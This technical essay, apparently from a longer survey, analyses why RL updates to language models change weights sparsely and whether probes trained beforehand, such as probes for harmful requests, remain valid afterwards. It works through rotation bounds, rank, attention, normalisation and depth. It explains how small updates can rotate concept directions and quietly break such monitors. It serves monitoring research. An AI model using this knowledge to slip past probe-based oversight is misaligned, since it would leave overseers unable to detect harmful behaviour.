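Zhu and colleagues try to explain both the size of the updates and where they land. They call their account the Three-Gate Theory:

- The KL anchor limits how far the policy moves in one step, through a penalty or through the clipping of large probability changes.
- Model geometry steers the step into directions where the pretrained weights leave room for change without much effect on the outputs.
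- Precision hides steps that are too small for bf16.

The KL anchor limits the size of the weight change under the assumption that every direction in which a step moves the weights has at least some effect on the outputs. Let K be the KL divergence caused by the step, and let μ be the smallest curvature along those directions, where curvature measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in the weights. For small K, the length of the weight change is then at most about √(2K/μ).

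This limit is loose when μ is small. With K = 0.0001 and μ = 1, the step's length is at most 0.014. With μ = 0.0001, the limit is 1.4, a hundred times larger. According to the theory, model geometry also steers updates towards low-curvature directions, where the limit is weakest. A small policy change can therefore accompany a large weight change if the weights move in ways that hardly affect the outputs.

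The evidence for model geometry relies on the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions. The matrix maps each input direction to its paired output direction and scales it by a factor called the singular value. The pairs with the largest singular values are the matrix's principal directions. If training rotates them, it changes which inputs the matrix amplifies most or which outputs it maps them to.

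Zhu and colleagues compared these directions before and after training in Qwen models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. Reinforcement learning rotated the principal directions little and left the singular values almost the same. SFT changed both more, even in the 14-billion model, where the SFT and RL versions did about equally well on maths. In the 1.5-billion model, the principal directions remained stable after the long ProRL run, even though over 60% of the weights had changed. This is a strong reason to distinguish the number of changed weights from the amount of structural change.

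They also report that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the entries that contribute most to a matrix's principal directions. This evidence is weaker because these entries tend to be large, and rounding hides more changes in large weights. Updates of equal size everywhere would therefore also appear to avoid them. Comparing the float32 changes would show whether reinforcement learning avoids these weights or rounding only makes it appear to.

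### Does rounding create the pattern or only amplify it?

Zhu and colleagues reply that precision can't be the whole explanation. Their training software keeps gradient sums and optimiser states in float32, so small gradients are not simply lost. They argue that the pretrained model consistently biases where training makes larger changes, and that bf16 makes this bias more visible. A related workshop paper, *Why RL Updates Look Sparse*, compares bf16 to a lens that amplifies the bias.

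Their main evidence is that separate runs change many of the same weights. They compared five models that other developers had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights that two runs both changed made up 55% to 60% of the weights that either run changed, depending on the matrix. Chance alone would give 37% to 47%.

The overlap between runs shows that the positions of the changed weights are not random, but rounding could still be the cause. All five runs began with the same weights, and in every run the small weights were the easiest to change in bf16. That alone would make the runs overlap more than the chance figure, which is calculated as if all the weights in a matrix were equally likely to change. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size. The changes do form stripes along particular rows and columns, which may reflect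 a real bias, but rounding could also produce stripes where whole rows have unusually small weights.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the layers compute. They rotated the matrix that produces an attention head's values and made a matching rotation in the matrix that takes those values as input, so the rotations cancelled out. In one layer they also shuffled the heads. After reinforcement learning, the overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the two rewritten layers and stayed high in the others.

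The researchers conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the bias. The result does show that the positions of the changed weights depend on the weights a run starts from. But a rotation also changes which individual entries are large or small, so a drop would also be expected if rounding were the cause. The model computed exactly the same function before and after the rewrite, so the positions depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two models with the same behaviour and concepts can therefore have very different maps of which weights change.

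Even when two RL runs change the same weights, they may move them in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* compares two pairs of RL models and finds that the two updates in each pair are almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. In the pair with 7 billion weights, 11.5% of the weights changed in both runs, and about half of those moved in opposite directions, as they would by chance. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder agreed much more. Of the 18.5% of weights that changed in both, only about a tenth moved in opposite directions. RL updates to the same starting model can therefore be similar or almost unrelated, so a probe that still works after one run needs to be tested again after another.

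### What the rotation bound covers

The stability of the principal directions might seem to settle the matter for concept directions, especially since Zhu and colleagues also give a theorem for it. They use a result by the mathematician Per-Åke Wedin. Let W be a weight matrix and ΔW its change in one training step. Let σₖ be its k-th largest singular value and θ the largest angle by which the space of its top k input or output directions rotates. The bound is

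sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length 1. If the gap between the two singular values is 1 and ‖ΔW‖ is 0.1, the rotation is at most about 6°. In this form the inequality is only approximate, because Wedin's theorem takes one of the two singular values from the changed matrix. Doubling the right-hand side makes it safe.

The bound is useful only when there is a clear gap between the singular values σₖ and σₖ₊₁. If they differ by only 0.1, the same change gives a right-hand side of 1, which allows any rotation. Zhu and colleagues derive their limit on ‖ΔW‖ from the KL divergence of a single step, and the changes can add up over 3,000 steps. For a whole run, the measured rotations are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

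A more basic problem is that the bound concerns the directions of a weight matrix, while a concept direction also depends on the activations that pass through it. Suppose a matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), so its singular values are 10 and 0.1 and the gap between them is 9.9. If positive and negative examples differ only in the second input coordinate, by 1, the mean difference in the output is (0, 0.1). If training then changes the first row to (10, 0.1), ‖ΔW‖ is 0.1 and the matrix's principal directions rotate by less than 0.6°. But the mean difference becomes (0.1, 0.1), a rotation of 45°.

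The concept rotates so far because the original matrix transmits it only weakly, so even a small change to the matrix is large by comparison. Concepts transmitted through the matrix's principal directions are better protected. If reinforcement learning does tend to change a matrix away from those directions, as Zhu and colleagues argue, then weakly transmitted concepts may be the most likely to rotate. Identifying them requires knowing the activations that reach the matrix as well as its weights.

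## The case that counting changed weights cannot bound a change in activations

In the last example, changing one weight out of four rotated a concept by 45°, although the matrix's principal directions hardly moved. The number of changed weights is an even weaker guide to activations than the movement of those directions. Two updates can change the same number of weights and move activations by very different amounts, because the effect of each change depends on its size and on the input it multiplies.

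### One matrix and one probe

Let D be the matrix of changes that training makes to a weight matrix W, so that the output on an input x changes by Dx. If a probe with weights w reads that output, its score changes by

w·Dx = Σ wᵢ Dᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the changed weights. Each term multiplies a change Dᵢⱼ by the input coordinate xⱼ that the weight reads and by the probe's weight wᵢ on the output coordinate that it writes to. The count of changed weights gives only the number of terms. On its own it limits nothing. One weight can shift the score by any amount if it changes enough, while adding a billionth to every weight would hardly shift it.

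A valid bound has to include the size of the changes. If k weights change and none of them changes by more than a, then

‖Dx‖ ≤ a√k ‖x‖,

and the probe's score changes by at most ‖w‖ times as much. Sparsity does help here, but only through the square root of k.

In the same algebra, a broken threshold and a rotated direction come from different terms. Suppose the matrix receives the same inputs as before. Let x̄ be their average, and let m be the average positive input minus the average negative one. The update shifts the average output by Dx̄, which can move both classes across an old threshold. It also changes the difference between the classes' average outputs from Wm to Wm + Dm, which is a rotation unless Dm is parallel to Wm.

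### The numbers for a realistic matrix

This example uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and an input whose coordinates come from a standard normal distribution. Each changed weight moves by 0.00012, which is one bf16 step for a weight of 0.02. These values are close to those of real models. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) gives a median weight magnitude of 0.025 for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, and the bf16 step at that magnitude is also 0.00012. That model's weights are somewhat larger than those in the example, which would make the percentages below smaller.

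Each output coordinate is a sum of 4,096 products. When their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum's typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms. The old output is therefore about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. If 20% of the row's weights (819) change, with random signs, the output moves by about 0.00012 × √819 = 0.0034, which is 0.3% of its old size. If all 4,096 change, it moves by 0.6%. Leaving 80% of the weights unchanged therefore reduces the movement by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, rather than 5.

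If the signs of the changes instead match the signs of the input coordinates they multiply, every term moves the output in the same direction. The average size of an input coordinate is 0.8, so the 819 changes add up to 0.00012 × 819 × 0.8 = 0.079, which is 6% of the old output.

| Share of the row's weights that change | Output moves by, random signs | Output moves by, signs match the input |
|---|---|---|
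| 1% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 31% |

An aligned change to a fifth of the weights moves the output ten times as far as a random change to all of them. The size of the input also matters. If one input coordinate is 50 instead of about 1, a single changed weight on that coordinate moves the output by 0.006, more than the 819 random changes combined.

If a probe has no special relation to the update, its output changes by about the same percentages as the output of a single row. Whether a 0.3% change is small enough depends on how far apart the concept's two classes are. If they differ by only 3% of the typical output, a 0.3% change is a tenth of that gap.

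### Are real changes aligned with the input?

There is a reason to expect some alignment between the weight changes and the inputs. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) show that the gradient of one token's probability with respect to a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input at that token and δ measures how the probability responds to each output coordinate. A plain gradient step on that token therefore adds a multiple of x to every row, so the signs of the changes within each row either all match those of x or all oppose them.

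Training averages such steps over many tokens with different inputs, which cancels much of the alignment, but even a small remainder can matter. If 20% of the weights change and 52% of those changes match the input in sign, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the systematic part of the movement is already about as large as the random part. The random-sign figure is therefore probably too low for inputs that resemble the training data, and for any component that most inputs share. The alignment is harder to predict for prompts unlike the training data, such as harmful requests after training on maths.

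However, many real changes are smaller than 0.00012, because reinforcement learning changes small weights most often, and the bf16 step for a weight of 0.001 is a sixteenth of the step for a weight of 0.02.

Measured updates also differ much more in size than in the number of weights changed. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, report an average update norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 10.75 after SFT, 0.79 after DPO and 0.01 after DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Even if SFT changed every weight and DAPO only a fifth of them, that difference would explain a factor of about 2.2 in a gap of about 1,000. The paper's text puts the gap at one to two orders of magnitude, which is still far more than the number of changed weights could explain. If reinforcement learning moves activations less than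 SFT does, the size of the changes explains this better than their number.

### A dense update that leaves a probe alone

The probe from the six-point example subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1). If training adds 0.3 to all four weights of a 2 × 2 matrix that produces those coordinates, both outputs move by 0.3(x₁ + x₂), and the probe's score stays the same for every input even though every weight has changed. A sparser update that adds 0.3 to only the top-left weight changes the score by 0.3x₁.

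The same construction works at any width. Subtracting the part that points along w from each column of an arbitrary update leaves an update that usually has no zero entries but can't change the probe's score on any input. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this imposes only 4,096 conditions on nearly 17 million changes. Nothing in training makes an update meet those conditions exactly for a given probe, so the construction shows only that a dense update can be harmless, not that it is likely to be.

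### Sparsity and rank are different properties

Mukherjee and colleagues found that sparse updates have almost full rank, but the rank of an update, like the number of weights it changes, cannot bound the change in activations. The table compares three updates to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

| Update | Weights changed | Rank of the update | Effect on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a matrix that copies its input | 4,096 | 4,096 | Every output grows by 1%, and no direction turns |
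| Change every weight in one row | 4,096 | 1 | One coordinate shifts for almost every input |
| Add the same row of changes to every row | 16.8 million | 1 | All coordinates shift by an equal amount |

The first two updates each change 1 weight in 4,096, but the first has full rank and the second has rank one. The full-rank update only scales old probe scores. (If the original matrix did something other than copy its input, the same update would add 1% of the input to the output, which could slightly change the output's direction.) The rank-one update can be more disruptive. If its row of changes lines up with the average input, it shifts the same coordinate in the same direction on nearly every prompt, and an old threshold that relies on that coordinate can fail. If the row also lines up with m, the concept direction rotates. The third update is the large version of the 2 × 2 example, and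 it does not affect any probe whose weights sum to zero.

If a square update D has full rank, every probe's score changes on at least one input. The measured ranks are 0.2% to 0.8% below the maximum, which in a 4,096-wide matrix leaves roughly 8 to 33 independent output directions that the update can't change. Only a probe that lies entirely within the space spanned by those directions is guaranteed to keep the same score on every input.

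But rank counts every direction the update writes to equally, even if the effect along it is tiny. An update that moves activations by 1 along one direction and by a millionth along another has rank two. Rounding to bf16 can also produce full rank by itself. A rank of 99.5% of the maximum is therefore not evidence that any particular concept direction has moved, or that training used all those directions.

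### How much of the update does the work

Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning seems to come from a much smaller part of the update than its rank suggests. Cai and colleagues applied the singular value decomposition to D itself, which splits it into a sum of rank-one matrices,

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from largest to smallest. For each weight matrix they kept only the first term, rescaled it to the norm of the whole update and added it to the starting model. Models built this way reached on average 99.17% of the reasoning performance of the fully trained models. On the maths benchmark MATH-500 the figure was 100% for DAPO, 62% for DPO and 2.5% for SFT.

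These percentages are ratios of accuracies rather than shares of the gain, which makes the result look stronger than it is. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 73.9% on a similar benchmark for Qwen3-8B-Base before RLVR and 88.5% afterwards. By Cai and colleagues' measure, that starting model would score 84% with no update, and a score of 99% would still mean about 94% of the gain.

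The contrast with SFT is less informative than it looks, because rescaling the first term must have broken the SFT model. Under DAPO, the first term's norm is 19.3% of the whole update's, so rescaling multiplies the term by about five. Under SFT, it is 7.7% of a far larger update's norm, and rescaling multiplies the term by thirteen. The SFT run started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and a relative accuracy of 2.5% is far below what that model achieves without any update. The test therefore can't show how much of what the model learned from SFT was in the first term.

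Wei and colleagues also report a "rank-1" result, but they use the term to describe the path of the updates over training. They flattened each matrix's update into a vector at every training step and found that these vectors follow almost a single line. The direction of that line, reshaped into a matrix, can have full rank. They estimated the direction from the first 15% to 20% of training and extrapolated to the end, which gave accuracies on MATH of 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% for three models, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. For one matrix and a fixed input, this implies that a probe's score would drift at a nearly constant rate as training continues.

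Other work also supports the view that RL updates are concentrated in a few components. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that a few leading components hold most of the energy in RLVR gradients, and that their share grows during training. *GeoRA* (2026) describes the subspaces of RL updates as compressible and builds a training method on that property. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) keeps one component per matrix when it transfers an update from a language model to one that handles images. It treats this as "a fixed empirical rule" and does not assume that the reasoning ability is a single direction.

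### Spectral rewiring

In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) connect the useful part of the update to the original weights. They project the largest components of D onto the singular directions of W. If U and V hold W's output and input directions, the projected update is UMVᵀ, where M = UᵀDV describes how training reconnects them. Diagonal entries of M strengthen or weaken existing pairings of input and output directions, while off-diagonal entries connect input directions to output directions they were not paired with in W.

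The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, over 32 attempts at each.

| Trained model | Starting model | Full RL | Projected update | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 1% |
| Polaris, 4B | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 30% |

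The researchers chose each rank as the smallest that matched full training on these benchmarks, so the percentages are somewhat optimistic. The last model, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, needed by far the largest share. Updates from longer training are also harder to compress. For JustRL, a run of more than 4,000 steps, the projected update reached about 43% and the full one about 52%.

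In the DeepScaleR model, keeping only the diagonal of M gave 30.7%, slightly worse than no update, while keeping only the off-diagonal entries gave 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recombines skills the model already has. This offers limited reassurance about concept directions, because an off-diagonal entry changes which of the available directions a given input activates, even though it leaves the set of directions alone. The 45° rotation in the last example came from such an entry, so a model's concepts can rotate while its basis stays the same.

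The result also seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions of W. Whether they conflict depends on how many of W's singular directions the projection keeps. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about this, because their algorithm computes only the top k but their definition of the subspace includes all of them. If the projection keeps them all, it leaves the update to a square matrix unchanged, including any part in the minor directions that Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning prefers. The reported sizes favour this reading. If the projection kept only the top 1% of directions, the matrices M for the 1.5-billion-parameter model would contain fewer than 50,000 numbers in total, but the paper reports 9 million.

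The controls give only mixed evidence that the working part depends on W. For DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, the largest components of D did about as well without projection on a single attempt, and projecting helped only over many attempts. A random projection reached 36.7%, more than half of the gain. Projecting did improve average accuracy elsewhere. It raised the 32-billion OLMo model's score on a coding benchmark from 68.2% to 69.1%. Merging DeepScaleR's update into a model trained on code gave 43.4% accuracy on AIME with the projection and 36.3% without it.

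Evidence for Zhu and colleagues' view comes partly from their own tests of adapters, which freeze W and train a small low-rank update. A version that starts from W's principal directions did no better than an ordinary adapter, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. *GCPO* (2026) adds that an update can lie mostly outside the principal directions overall but still overlap with them in brief spikes. These spikes often came before a fall in accuracy, and deliberately amplifying the overlap lowered accuracy. *ISO* (2026), a follow-up to Zhu and colleagues' paper, proposes that RLVR can reuse W's singular values and acquire new behaviour by changing the input and output directions attached to them. If so, unchanged singular values do not show that the directions are unchanged.

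### What a small working part means for an old probe

If an update really had rank one, checking a probe against it would be easy. With D = σuvᵀ, the output changes by

Dx = σ(v·x)u,

so every input moves along the same line u, and the probe's score changes by σ(v·x)(w·u). A probe perpendicular to u would be unaffected. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, so most probes for unrelated concepts would change very little.

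Real updates also contain the components that the rank-one models leave out. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO runs, the first component has 19.3% of the update's norm but only 3.7% of its squared norm. For an input with no special relation to the update, about 96% of the squared movement therefore comes from the other components. Those components may add little to maths accuracy, but the deployed model includes them, and a probe trained before the update is exposed to all of the movement.

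Ye and colleagues kept only the first term and tested the models on tasks outside maths. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, and from 78.2% to 74.6% on an instruction-following test. Three other models trained only with RLVR also lost roughly 4 points each on SafetyBench. The researchers conclude that the smaller terms preserve these abilities.

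The drop in Qwen's SafetyBench score may come from scaling up the first component rather than from removing the rest. This explanation fits the result at least as well, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model that training started from, scored 78.3% without any of the components. Under either explanation, two updates that improve maths about equally can differ in their effect on safety, so a probe for harmful requests needs to be tested separately on the full update.

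## How small weight changes pass through attention, normalisation and depth

The arithmetic for a single matrix held its inputs fixed, but in a trained model they change too, because every layer reads a residual stream that earlier layers have already altered. Attention and normalisation also respond nonlinearly, so the same small change can have almost no effect on one prompt and a large effect on another.

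### Attention

Attention moves information between tokens. For the current token, an attention head computes a query vector q. For each token j that it can read from, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The token's score is sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√m, where m is the number of coordinates in q. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1,

aⱼ = e^sⱼ / Σ e^sᵢ,

and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors, Σ aⱼvⱼ.

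The ratio of two tokens' attention weights is a₁/a₂ = e^(s₁ − s₂), so raising the first score by δ multiplies the ratio by e^δ. If a head attends to two tokens with equal scores, δ = 1 moves the split from 50/50 to 73/27. Suppose their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output then rotates by 25°, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.73, 0.27), because the head copies more from the first token, although neither value vector has changed. If the first token already had 99% of the weight, the same δ would raise it only to 99.6%. Heads are therefore most sensitive to score changes on prompts where several tokens share most of the attention.

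A score change of 1 is large for a single RL update. In a head with 128 coordinates of typical size 1, q has a norm of about 11.3. If two perpendicular keys have the same norm and q changes by 0.3%, the gap between their scores changes by at most 0.05, which would move a 50/50 attention split to 51/49. But q also depends on the residual stream. If changes in earlier layers have moved q by 5%, the gap could change by up to 0.8, and the split could reach 69/31.

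The same reasoning applies to any number of tokens. A lemma in *From Small to Large* (2025) implies that if no score changes by more than δ, no attention weight changes by more than a factor of e^(2δ). *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) finds that attention's worst-case sensitivity to its inputs grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and on real data at least as fast as the fourth root. A probe that still works on short prompts may therefore need a separate test on long ones.

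### Normalisation

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block, which processes every token separately. Before each block, the model normalises the residual stream. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

Here d is the number of coordinates and γᵢ is a learned gain. The gain is the same for every token, so raising γᵢ by 10% always makes coordinate i of the normalised vector 10% larger. This has the same effect as raising the corresponding column of weights by 10% in every matrix that takes the vector as input. A concept direction of (1, 1) would become (1.1, 1), a rotation of about 3°.

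According to *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), normalisation gains account for only about 120,000 of the 1.7 billion parameters in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. An update that changed every gain and nothing else would have a sparsity above 99.99%, yet it could rescale every coordinate of every block's input.

The denominator, RMS(x), depends on every coordinate, so changing one rescales all the others. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000. If the large one grows by 10%, RMS(x) rises from 15.7 to 17.2, and the others shrink by 9% after normalisation. A probe's score on the normalised vector could then fall below its old threshold even if the coordinates it reads had not changed before normalisation. Very large activations occur in real models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports a maximum activation of 148,480 in an ordinary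 transformer with 145 million parameters, but doesn't specify whether it was in the residual stream.

### Training only the normalisation parameters

Training only the gains and biases of the normalisation layers can adapt a model, although the early evidence comes from supervised training of older designs. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) proposed this method, and *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention* (2023) used it to adapt language models to images. The simplest version in the 2023 paper trained 0.004% of the parameters, beat full fine-tuning by 10% on three tasks and trailed it by 7.9% on a broader benchmark. For BERT, a language model from 2018, *LayerNorm* (2024) reports that training the normalisation layers works about as well as training all the biases, with a fifth as many parameters.

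The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths with a range of methods, one of which changed only the normalisation parameters. They report average accuracies of 40.5% before training, 41.8% after normalisation-only training and 44.9% after full training, although they describe the normalisation-only result as a collapse. The averages also don't match the six benchmark scores in the same table, whose means are 36.6%, 36.1% and 38.8%. Going by these means, normalisation-only training may not have improved accuracy at all, but full training improved it by only about two points, so there was little to gain.

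Another method in that comparison, IA³, learns scaling factors for keys, values and MLP activations. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 55.4% on MATH-500 and from 32.4% to 0.7% on AIME 2024, so rescaling coordinates can change a model's behaviour a great deal, though in this case for the worse. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) finds that tiny adapters often improve a model nearly as much as full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning and only in large models. Each adapter parameter can affect many weights, so training few parameters does not imply a sparse update.

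Ordinary RL runs leave the normalisation gains almost unchanged in bf16, probably because of rounding. In those models, normalisation is more likely to spread a change in a large coordinate to other coordinates than to introduce a new change through its gains.

### How deviations add up over layers

Let hₗ be the starting model's residual stream after layer l, for all tokens together, and let Fₗ be the function that computes what the layer adds to it. Let h′ₗ and F′ₗ be the same for the trained model, and let eₗ = h′ₗ − hₗ be the accumulated deviation. Subtracting one model's stream from the other's gives

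eₗ = eₗ₋₁ + [F′ₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(h′ₗ₋₁)] + [Fₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)].

The first bracket is the layer's own change, cₗ, which comes from its changed weights. The second is the old layer's response to the deviation it receives. For small deviations, this response is approximately Jₗeₗ₋₁, where Jₗ is a matrix of the layer's sensitivities to its input. So

eₗ ≈ (I + Jₗ)eₗ₋₁ + cₗ,

where I is the identity matrix, which passes the old deviation on unchanged. A layer with no changed weights has cₗ = 0, but it still passes on, and may amplify, what earlier layers changed.

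Suppose a model has 28 layers, as Qwen2.5-7B does, and each layer adds a deviation equal to 0.3% of the stream's norm. We assume for now that the norm stays constant. If the deviations point in independent directions, their squared sizes add up, and the total is 0.3% × √28, or about 1.6%. If they all point the same way, the total is 0.3% × 28, or about 8%. If each layer also amplifies the deviation it receives by 5%, the aligned total is 0.3% × (1.05²⁸ − 1)/0.05, or about 18%. The table includes the other combinations.

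| What each layer does to earlier deviation | Final deviation, independent changes | Final deviation, aligned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 5% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Passes it on unchanged | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Amplifies it by 5% | 3.6% | 17.5% |

The same layer-by-layer weight changes can therefore produce final deviations that differ by a factor of nearly 20. When a concept's class means are 10% of the stream's norm apart and no activation moves by more than 1.6% of that norm, the earlier bound limits the concept direction's rotation to under 20°. If activations can move by up to 8.4%, the bound no longer limits the rotation.

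Reinforcement learning trains all the layers together to make the same answers more likely, so the layers' changes may partly align. Assuming that these changes are independent, which would be natural for rounding errors, is therefore less safe here.

### What damps the growth

The best measurements of how small weight changes accumulate come from quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded most of the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. By the end of the network, the residual stream had deviated by about 15% of its norm on web text and 25% on average over three datasets, but accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points on average. A randomly initialised model with almost the same rounding error had a relative deviation 6.7 times as large as the pretrained model's. The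 size of the weight error therefore explains only part of the deviation, and pretraining must have made the model less sensitive to such errors.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cancellation. If uₗ is everything that layer l adds to the deviation, then

‖eₗ‖² = ‖eₗ₋₁‖² + ‖uₗ‖² + 2eₗ₋₁·uₗ.

The last term is negative when the new deviation opposes the old one. For example, adding (−0.3, 0.4) to an earlier deviation of (1, 0) gives (0.7, 0.4), which is shorter. In the pretrained model, this cancellation offset 63.4% of the error that the layers would otherwise have added, measured in squared relative terms. Removing the cancellation in 32 of the 64 layers, while keeping the size of each layer's new error, almost tripled the final relative deviation.

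The rising norm of the residual stream offset another 18.4%. As layers add their outputs, the stream usually grows, so an error of fixed size becomes a smaller share of it. Normalisation then divides the stream, including the error, by this larger norm. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same effect for a single block, but does not determine whether errors grow or shrink over many layers.

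*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) estimates how much a rising norm can limit the accumulated change. If the residual stream's norm grows as √l, a change of fixed size in layer l is only 1/√l as large relative to the stream. Suppose the first layer's change is 0.3% and later layers preserve relative deviations. Over 28 layers, the squared changes add up to 0.3² × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28), so the total change is about 0.6%. With a constant norm it would be 1.6%. The sum of squares grows only logarithmically with depth. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) had already proved this for untrained transformers that normalise before each block. In trained GPT-2 models, Tarawneh found that amplification fell by half between 12 and 48 layers, but the deeper models were also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.

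Cancellation has less general support, since Tarawneh looked for it in smaller networks and didn't find it. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer amplified the error it received in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller models kept amplifying the error through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly preserved it or damped it slightly. Measurements of drift in a small RL-trained model may therefore overestimate the drift in a large one.

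Researchers have also disturbed activations directly. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added steering vectors to the residual stream and found that the stream moved back towards its original direction over later layers. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), disturbances grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. But *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found that three language models concentrate disturbances in a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Concepts represented in those dimensions may move much more than average, even if disturbances shrink overall.

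The 4-bit weights had a cosine of 0.9955 with the originals, which corresponds to a relative change of about 9%. The RL stage in the open OLMo models changed the weights by less than 0.5%. *Chaos in reason* also found that the size of a disturbance at each layer was proportional to its initial size. If deviations caused by weight changes scale in the same way, a rough estimate for RL is a deviation of about 1%, compared with the 15% to 25% seen after rounding.

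The estimate combines figures from different models and assumes that an RL update behaves like rounding error. But an RL update may align with the inputs and across layers, and so avoid the cancellation that makes rounding harmless. A measured deviation far above 1% would suggest that this is happening.

### Why worst-case bounds don't settle the question

Guaranteeing that activations move little would require a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that a function's outputs never differ by more than K times the difference between its inputs. The simplest bound for a stack of layers is the product of the individual layers' bounds. If each of 28 layers can at most double a difference, the combined bound is 2²⁸, or about 270 million, even if no real prompt leads to amplification close to that.

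Standard self-attention has no finite bound on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input, so Newhouse and colleagues built transformers with such a bound. A 145-million-parameter version with a bound below 10 predicted only 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation in that matching model was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it was operating far from its worst case.

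Such a bound can't settle whether concept directions can be reused, because it allows almost any movement in the activations but doesn't show that they actually move far. In the toy experiments of *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025), the measured amplification across layers stayed below the bound at every setting, even though the theory predicted the effect of attention almost perfectly. Running the same prompts through both models is more informative.

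### Similarity by layer after reinforcement learning

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, made this comparison with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models place the same prompts in a similar arrangement. Let X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row per prompt. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the dot product of every pair of prompts in each model. The measure is

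CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, subtracts the averages from both tables and then sums the products of matching entries, up to a constant. CKA is therefore the cosine between two centred tables of similarities, and ranges from 0 to 1.

CKA compares only relationships between prompts, so shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling all the activations doesn't change CKA. In the six-point example, flipping the sign of every activation leaves CKA at 1 but reduces the old probe's AUC to 0. Moving only the positive points by (2, 2) lowers CKA to 0.83, yet the old probe still separates the classes perfectly. CKA alone therefore doesn't show whether a fixed probe still works.

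The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On maths prompts, CKA between the residual streams before and after training stayed above 0.9 in every layer. On prompts that called for a tool the model didn't have, CKA fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers, and the model made up tools or their results more often. Activations can therefore change more on unrelated prompts than on the training task. However, the two sets of prompts may differ in variety, which also affects CKA. The paper also gives no baseline, such as a comparison with SFT.

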